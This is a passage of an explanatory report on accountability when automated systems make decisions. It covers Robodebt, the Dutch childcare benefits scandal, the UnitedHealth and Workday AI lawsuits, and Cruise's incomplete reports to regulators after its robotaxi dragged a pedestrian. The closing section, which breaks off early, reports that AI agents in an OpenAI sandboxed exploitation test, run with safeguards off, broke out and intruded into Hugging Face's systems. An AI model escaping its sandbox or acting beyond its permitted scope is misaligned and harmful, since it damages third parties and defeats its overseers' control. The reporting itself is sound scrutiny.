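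The court approved the second settlement, worth another A$475 million, on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had once expected. Taxpayers paid that money, so the settlements did not punish the people who had run the scheme.

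The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the code of conduct for officials, examined 16 people. In September 2024 it reported that 12 of them had broken the code, 97 times in all. It named Campbell and Renée Leon, her successor at DHS, but could no longer discipline them because both had left the public service. The Royal Commission had already recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former officials.

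Holmes also referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate. It said that new evidence was unlikely and that it had no power to impose a sanction, in a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. Paul Brereton, the head of the NACC, had delegated the decision because of a possible conflict of interest, which Jones traces to Brereton's service in the Army Reserve alongside Campbell. An independent inspector found that Brereton had still been too involved, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reviewed the decision not to investigate.

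The review led to an investigation, which began on 4 April 2025 and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It concluded that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Witnesses have to answer the NACC's questions even if the answers incriminate them, but the law prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them. The NACC thought that without Withnell's admissions there would be reasonable doubt about his role and his state of mind. The same was true of Wilson. This protection has a sound purpose, since the two might have admitted nothing without it, but it also meant that no criminal court could use the clearest explanation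 Australia got of what they had done. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* doubts that either will suffer much beyond damage to their reputation.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claimed that the NACC had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. Holmes thought he should have asked why a proposal that had needed legislation suddenly did not. The NACC had to decide whether he was corrupt, which is much harder to establish, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The NACC held its hearings in private, so the public could not watch it test his evidence. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that public hearings before the New South Wales anti-corruption body did not prevent later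 convictions.

The Australian government says it accepted all of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. One was to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but IDM noted in 2024 that no such body existed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay their childcare provider and receive a benefit that covers part of the bill. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The office sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for checking, without telling them what had produced the scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Parents could also lose payments without being flagged by the model, because fraud teams investigated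 whole childcare agencies and the office could stop payments to all of an agency's clients.

For many families, most of the damage came from the rule for reclaiming benefits. If a parent received €9,000 towards a €10,000 bill but could prove paying only €800 of the remaining €1,000, the office would reclaim the full €9,000. As in Australia, parents had to prove their entitlement, often without knowing which document the office thought was missing.

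The office said the law left it no choice. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed. In October 2019, without waiting for parliament to change the law, the Council reinterpreted it and ruled that the office could take a parent's circumstances into account and reclaim less. The Council later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes the case of one mother of three. The office withheld or reclaimed more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, though part of that was justified. It also deducted old debts from her rent and health insurance allowances. From 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute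 it.

The Dutch benefits office also had a warning from its own staff. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensation.

In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. One junior minister had already resigned over the affair, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Resignation is normally the heaviest penalty a parliament can impose on ministers, but an election was only two months away. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he formed another government.

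The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. It fined the tax authority another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a fraud blacklist that had contained about 270,000 people. Such fines go to the treasury, so one part of the state was in effect paying another.

The Dutch finance ministry had reported its own benefits office to prosecutors for possible extortion and discrimination. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because the office was immune as part of the state and they saw no grounds to suspect individual officials. They thought politicians should answer for the matter.

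Dutch compensation has been slow but substantial. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. By March 2026, about 19,000 had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received payment. One of the bodies handling these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In October 2026, the cabinet proposed clearer deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

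Fixed sums speed up redress, but they suit some families badly. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* criticises them for treating two years of uncertainty like sixteen. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague went beyond the fixed sums for the mother's three children, who had each received between €6,000 and €8,000. It held the state liable for the children's own losses because the state could have foreseen the harm to the whole family. The court called the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on the ruling.

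### The accountability sink

Dan Davies, a British writer on economics, described the accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). One of his examples is an airline passenger who complains to the gate staff about a cancelled flight. The staff did not make the policy and cannot change it, while the managers who made it never hear the complaint. An accountability sink hands a decision to a rule or process, so the person applying it can truthfully say it was not their choice, and it stops complaints from reaching anyone who could change the rule.

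People who received Robodebt letters faced a system in which responsibility could be passed on at every level. Compliance officers could point to the software, which applied income averaging automatically, DHS could point to Cabinet's approval of the scheme, and ministers could point to the proposal's statement that no new law was needed. In the Dutch case, responsibility was deflected more through the law itself. Officials cited the statute, judges upheld their reading of it, and the politicians who had demanded a hard line on fraud did not decide individual cases.

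Officials still made choices of their own. Withnell chose how to word the amendments, Wilson chose what to tell the Ombudsman, and DHS chose to leave a telephone number off its letters. In the Netherlands, the office claimed that a statute bound it, but judges later read that statute differently. Holmes's inquiry collected more than 958,000 documents and could trace many of the Australian choices to the people who made them.

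Davies's accountability sink explains the recipients' position better than it explains why the schemes lasted. Senior people received repeated warnings about Robodebt, so a lack of feedback cannot explain its survival. Officials had to maintain the sink that protected them, and some did so by ignoring or hiding those warnings. They could do this partly because few of the people affected could force a public answer, and DHS could drop a debt when someone like Masterton came close.

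The view that identifiable officials made identifiable choices also has a limit, because blame for the scheme as a whole is spread over ministers, managers and lawyers in two departments. This is the problem of many hands again, and some of these people could honestly say that they had seen only part of the scheme. The NACC did not set out to judge who was to blame for all of it. It investigated specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and its two findings of corruption concern misleading statements to colleagues and to the Ombudsman.

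## Who made the decision when software helped turn people down?

Robodebt's designers took officials out of most decisions. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, says doctors still decide when it stops paying for a patient's care, and its software informs their decisions. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, says employers who use the software still decide whom to reject. Patients are suing UnitedHealth and job applicants are suing Workday, alleging that the software in effect made the decisions. Neither case has reached trial, so these allegations are unproven.

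### What nH Predict estimates

Many older Americans get Medicare, the government health insurance program, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, a patient may move to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. The plan pays for this care only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria. A firm called naviHealth has managed this care for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020.

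naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar patients from the past. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much therapy they will have there and how much function they will regain. It also estimates the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need after leaving. UnitedHealth's account of how a stay ends has four steps:

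1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physiotherapist, sets a date to review the patient's case. nH Predict helps the coordinator choose the date, but the coordinator has the final say.
2. The coordinator collects records from the facility, then either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor, called a medical director. Coordinators cannot refuse care themselves.
3. The medical director reads the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria.
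4. If the medical director decides against a longer stay, the patient gets a notice that coverage is ending. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing.

On this account, nH Predict affects when someone reviews a case but not what they decide. The timing still matters because the insurer can stop paying at each review. If a patient needs 25 days and nH Predict estimates 17, a review around day 17 could end the stay too early. A careful doctor would approve the extra days, so the estimate becomes a limit only if the staff defer to it.

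### How the estimate allegedly became a limit

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the estimate override the patients' own doctors. BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes their claim that nH Predict enabled the insurer to "prematurely and in bad faith discontinue payment". STAT, a health news outlet, had investigated UnitedHealth before the lawsuit. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts that STAT reported internal documents showing that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected.

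One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an employee's average, a short stay could offset a long one, but the employee would then have a reason to look for patients to send home early.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins also cited a US Senate investigation in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is better evidence about the combined effect of naviHealth's staff, procedures and software than about the software alone, because they all arrived at the same time. Care after a hospital stay also includes care in rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth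 says it does not use nH Predict. The company also says the Senate investigators looked at other tools, including a proposed one for flagging likely appeals.

UnitedHealth's own filing complicates its claim that nH Predict played no part in doctors' decisions. From 2019 until May 2023, staff who handled requests for admission to a nursing facility ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. The company's lawyers told the court that medical directors had "never relied" on nH Predict to deny these requests. That goes further than the sworn statement they cited, in which Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. She described the old practice but did not explain what the doctors did with the reports.

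### Why the 90 per cent error rate is not established

The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, a figure they base on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. If very few patients appeal, the error rate across all denials could be very different. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Ninety per cent of the appeals have succeeded, but nobody has tested the other 99,800 denials. The insurer's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if all of them were mistaken.

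Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the success rate of appeals probably overstates the error rate across all denials. But some patients with equally strong cases will be too ill to appeal or have no relative to help them, so the denials that were never appealed may still include many mistakes.

A random sample of all denials would give a much better estimate. If independent doctors reviewed 400 of them and found 40 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between about 7 and 13 per cent. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of patients and got no reply. It proposed this to identify the staff involved, but the records might also help show how often the denials were wrong.

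nH Predict forecasts a patient's length of stay, so its error is the difference between the forecast and the time the patient needed. Even a sound estimate of wrongful denials would not measure that error. An overturned denial is evidence of a bad decision, and if UnitedHealth has described its process accurately, a doctor made that decision. The plaintiffs are trying to prove that the software was to blame, so counting overturned denials as software errors assumes their conclusion.

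Comparing the forecasts with actual stays could also mislead. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the family cannot afford another week, the patient goes home and the forecast looks accurate.

A 90 per cent success rate on appeal is still not reassuring. If the figure is right, UnitedHealth's denials are usually overturned when patients appeal, but few patients do. Without an appeal, no outside body asks the insurer to justify the denial, and the patient never receives the detailed explanation. Even when a patient wins, the insurer may have to pay only for care it already owed. In the example, it would keep the savings from 99,820 denials, however many of them were wrong.

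### What the Minnesota court will decide

The lawsuit, which began in November 2023, might have examined these denials together, but in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke that promise by using nH Predict. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* quotes Tunheim's view that "the court need only review insurance documents to resolve these claims".

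The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong. They could also lose if doctors made the decisions themselves but made them badly. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they base one measure of damages on the promise, arguing that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the promised review process.

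The lawsuit has given the plaintiffs access to information that no patient could get by appealing. In March 2026 Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, its developers' goals and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The order also covers how much UnitedHealth expected to save on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. She did not require the source code or the underlying data. UnitedHealth had until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026).

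UnitedHealth has since added a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had waited too long, but Elkins allowed the change on 1 September. The *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. They still have to persuade the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members.

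### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that four other applicants over 40 make similar claims. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

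The claims now before the court largely concern disparate impact, which occurs when a hiring practice disproportionately screens out a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. When many employers using the same software reject the same person, the cause could be the software, the applicant's qualifications or the competition for the jobs. To tell these apart, someone would have to compare how the software treated similarly qualified applicants who differ in age, race or health.

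Workday sells several tools that could have contributed to the rejections. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes one called Candidate Skills Match, which assesses how well an applicant's skills fit a job. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose tools help employers review candidates and find people for open positions. Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions and that it does not reject anyone.

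Lin had to decide whether discrimination law could reach a company that supplies hiring software but does not do the hiring. In 2024 she rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency. But as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin ruled only that a supplier could be liable as an agent. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's customers delegated the job.

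Without that ruling, both companies could more easily have avoided responsibility. An employer could have said it used a standard product that it did not design, while Workday could have said it only sold the product. In June 2026, Lin went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability.

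In May 2025 Lin also allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* calls the standard for this step a "low bar". Workday objected that it did not reject applicants. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin replied that a low score could itself amount to a recommendation not to hire someone. She left open how much weight employers gave these recommendations.

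Workday also objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026). That month Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

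### Who has the applicants' data?

The comparison that could test Mobley's claim requires applicant records, which Workday's contracts have made harder to get. In May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants. Under Workday's standard contract, the customer owns this data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some third parties had already responded to the plaintiffs' demands for data by telling them to ask Workday, so the plaintiffs were sent back and forth over the evidence, much as they had been over the hiring decisions. Beeler encouraged both sides to work something out.

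Beeler also let Workday keep the results of its bias tests secret. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Beeler held that mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet" did not waive the privilege. Companies can therefore advertise that they test for bias without letting a court see what they found. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to put their bias testing under lawyers' direction. Following this advice could keep some of the best evidence about a hiring tool from the courts that have to judge it.

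Workday had to produce reports on its own workforce because it uses the same tools to hire. The reports may show whether Workday had reason to suspect a problem, but they cannot show how the tools affected applicants at thousands of other companies.

### How to tell whether a human reviewer really decides

A human can sign off on a decision without having much influence over it. A reviewer in that position may mainly serve to take the blame if something goes wrong, which would make them a moral crumple zone. Four things would help show whether the reviewer really decides:

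- **Time per case.** The reviewer needs long enough to read the file and form an opinion.
- **Rate of disagreement.** If reviewers almost never depart from the software's suggestion, they may be deferring to it. The software may also just be good, so it helps to slip in cases with known mistakes and see whether reviewers catch them.
- **Access to reasons.** The reviewer needs the person's records and some account of what produced the software's result. A bare score is hard to argue with.
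- **Freedom to overrule without penalty.** Reviewers' pay, targets and disciplinary records should not push them towards agreeing with the software.

The court records say little about most of these.

| Test | nH Predict | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | UnitedHealth reports about 122 full-time medical directors but gives no time per review | No figure for the time employers spend on low-scoring applicants |
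| Rate of disagreement | No figure for how often stays run past the estimate | No figure for how often employers advance low-scoring applicants |
| Access to reasons | UnitedHealth says medical directors review the patient's clinical information; it does not say what explanation of the estimate they see | Not established what explanation employers see beside a score |
| Freedom to overrule | UnitedHealth says medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny; Elkins ordered records on coordinators | Not established whether recruiters face pressure to follow the scores |

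The number of medical directors means little without their caseload. If each works 1,800 hours a year, 122 directors have about 220,000 hours in total. That would allow more than two hours per review for 100,000 reviews, but only 13 minutes per review for a million. UnitedHealth has agreed to tell the plaintiffs how many notices ending coverage it issued, which would help with this calculation. The plaintiffs would also need to know how many referred cases the directors approved, and how many they handled for the other insurers that naviHealth serves.

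The most revealing dispute is over the fourth test. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. But they can approve it, and by UnitedHealth's own account a medical director sees only the cases that coordinators don't approve. A coordinator who gets into trouble for approving long stays therefore has a reason to refer more patients to medical directors, even if those doctors are free to disagree. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce coordinators' performance, pay and disciplinary records from November 2017 onwards. Those records should help show whether the 1 per cent goal existed and what happened to employees who missed it.

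For Workday, the answers may vary by customer. Its defence would be much stronger where an employer read every application and ignored the scores than where an employer never opened applications with low scores. The plaintiffs will need evidence from the employers, whom they have not sued, to find out how common each practice is.

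## What did Cruise tell its regulators after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian?

UnitedHealth and Workday hold much of the evidence in the lawsuits against them, and regulators investigating a crash can depend on a company as much as those plaintiffs do. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, but staff did not mention it when they briefed state and federal regulators a few hours later.

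Much of the public evidence comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired about three weeks after the crash. Its lawyers reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. Cruise attached a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had also hired.

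### The collision and the dragging

At about 9:29 p.m. the woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her over the Nissan and into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car's software had tracked her accurately until then but could not track her steadily as she tumbled. The car started to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

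Cruise later said that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent was slightly more cautious, finding that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either.

Exponent's findings on the dragging were much worse for Cruise. The car halted for less than a tenth of a second with the woman underneath. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull out of traffic after some side collisions. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software wrongly registered a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map ruled out the lane as a stopping place.

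So the car started moving again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The software never identified the woman under the car. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### Who knew, and when

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone in Cruise's leadership knew of the dragging that night. Executives concentrated on correcting the first news stories, which had left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise. Shortly after midnight, communications staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a false line for reporters, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck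 pedestrian".

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in an internal chat channel with 77 employees in it. A crisis meeting at 6:00 and a senior leadership meeting at 6:45 both discussed the dragging. At 6:28 staff also got a link to a 45-second video that showed it. (The video had been available since 2:14, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone.)

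Senior leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement. One person told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders feared losing credibility if they edited it. An employee described them in a message as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to respond.

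### What each agency heard

Cruise staff held five briefings on 3 October. Those briefed included the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received a copy of the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Staff played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | No copy recorded |
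| NHTSA | The video stalled; staff did not mention the dragging | The same afternoon |
| DMV | The two sides dispute what the video showed; staff did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | A Cruise employee telephoned and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly; officials noticed the movement and asked about it | No copy recorded |

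Staff had expected NHTSA to ask about the car's movement, which deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the "Biggest issue candidly" at a preparatory meeting, according to an employee's notes. The team drafted an answer, but the video kept freezing and NHTSA never asked. During the call, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Accounts differ on whether Wood or a NHTSA official said it first. Nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done this.

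NHTSA also required a written report within a day, including "post-crash details". Cruise left the report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. He sent a draft to Fenrick and two other colleagues for approval, and nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's condition, and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise finally included the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

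The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most Cruise participants recalled playing the full version, although one agreed with the DMV. A check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Ten days later, according to people from Cruise, a DMV official complained that a new video lacked the nine camera views the DMV had seen before. The 45-second version had nine views, so staff may well have played it, but the complaint does not show that it played to the end.

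The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered the agency video. In a declaration the CPUC (2023) filed, its analyst said that Cruise's employee had told her the car stopped immediately and had not offered her any video. The employee says he offered it and she declined, and some of Cruise's internal messages support his account.

### Why staff let the video do the talking

Cruise staff normally briefed regulators by playing a video and waiting for questions. Several told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". This method worked only if the connection held, the official watched closely and someone from Cruise knew the facts. Some of the people briefing officials learned of the dragging while watching the video with them, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

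Showing the video made the dragging clear in only one meeting, the afternoon one with the city departments. Officials had the video replayed as many as six times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise staff said yes. One Cruise employee, who was also seeing the video for the first time, compared the moment the car set off again to a "jolt of lightning".

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It said senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have taken charge, and it did not blame Wood, whose home connection had failed, or the paralegal. The software engineer Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks such behaviour is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably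 more open than most. If he is right, replacing Cruise's managers would not fix the wider problem.

Quinn Emanuel also found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city, which counts heavily against a company-wide plan to hide the dragging. The argument is weaker on whether individuals kept quiet after realizing that an agency had missed the dragging. Two interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

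In its *Consent Order* (2024), NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". Cruise admitted the charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

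That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. The two may be partly compatible, since prosecutors charged the company and an intent to "influence" an investigation sounds broader than an intent to deceive. Neither is ideal evidence of what individual employees were thinking, because Cruise made the admission to avoid prosecution and the finding came from lawyers the company had hired.

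### What Cruise paid for

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, based on $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the full details. Cruise had offered $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) called the fine the maximum penalty. However, an earlier CPUC ruling had raised the possibility of using other penalty provisions, and Fortune (2024) had reported a possible fine of $1.5 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024).

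| Consequence | Amount or extent | What it answered for |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Driverless operation in California | Both the car's behaviour and the incomplete account |
| Recall, November 2023 | 950 driving systems | The dragging |
| Departures, by January 2024 | 11 employees involved in the briefings | The incomplete account |
| Layoffs, December 2023 | 24 per cent of staff | Neither directly; they followed the suspension and recall |
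| Settlement with the woman | $8 million | Her injuries |
| CPUC penalty, June 2024 | $112,500 | The incomplete account |
| NHTSA civil penalty, September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | The incomplete reports |
| Deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 fine and three years of conditions | The false report |
| Closure of the robotaxi business, December 2024 | GM stopped funding it | Neither directly; GM cited costs and competition |

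The three government penalties total $2,112,500, all for what Cruise said or left out. No agency fined Cruise for dragging the woman. A likely reason is that the reporting breach was much easier to prove. NHTSA had required crash reports from companies with automated cars since 2021, three years after the Tempe crash, and explicitly asked for post-crash details on its form. To penalise the dragging itself, an agency would have needed either a rule about how a driverless car must behave after a collision or proof that the design was unlawfully unsafe.

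The DMV's suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. The DMV gave two grounds for it, the safety of the cars and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover. The order doesn't show whether the DMV would have acted so quickly if Cruise's staff had described the dragging on the first day. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported that the CPUC's own suspension of Cruise's passenger permit was still in force after the June fine.

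In Tempe, prosecutors had charged the safety driver and not Uber. Cruise's car had no safety driver, and prosecutors criminally charged the company. They can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. They counted it in Cruise's favour that employees the company had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

### How regulators came to depend on Cruise

Authorities that rely on a company for the facts can judge only what the company shows them. Cruise had the car, the sensor data, the video and the staff who could interpret them. On the night of the crash, police let Cruise take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it. In exchange, Cruise gave them a 14-second clip that did not include the dragging.

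Two agencies learned of the dragging from sources other than Cruise's spoken account. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. The DMV said it heard about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV then asked Cruise for footage from nine cameras. On 13 October, Cruise staff showed it six views, leaving out the lower front cameras that showed the pullover most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. A regulator that can demand raw recordings is therefore in a much stronger position than one that only gets a briefing, but it has to know which recordings to ask for.

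The CPUC still relied on Cruise's evidence when it judged the company. It ordered Cruise to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to its settlement proposal and, according to SFist, rejected calls for an independent investigation. The report is more credible because it was candid enough to embarrass Cruise badly. But the lawyers interviewed no regulators. Several contractors who had been at the scene or had monitored the car remotely also declined to talk or did not reply, some of them after Cruise had laid them off.

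In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out a larger gap in Quinn Emanuel's report. The firm was working for GM as well as Cruise, but it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length and disclosed none of GM's. What GM knew in October 2023 matters because its chief executive, Mary Barra, had become chair of Cruise's board in 2018, according to Fortune (2024). Even federal prosecutors, who had FBI agents working on the case, credited Cruise with sharing information that the government could not otherwise have obtained. Outsiders reading OpenAI's reports on its own incidents similarly depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

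## Why did OpenAI's tests continue after staff saw warning signs?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. On 27 June, on-call staff worked out much of what the agents were doing and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons. Its explanation is that leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what the signs meant, which may be true but does not explain the advice given on 27 June.

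Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both released on 26 August. Neither names the employees who made the decisions.

### The test and the timeline

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It switched off safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research prototype. The prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

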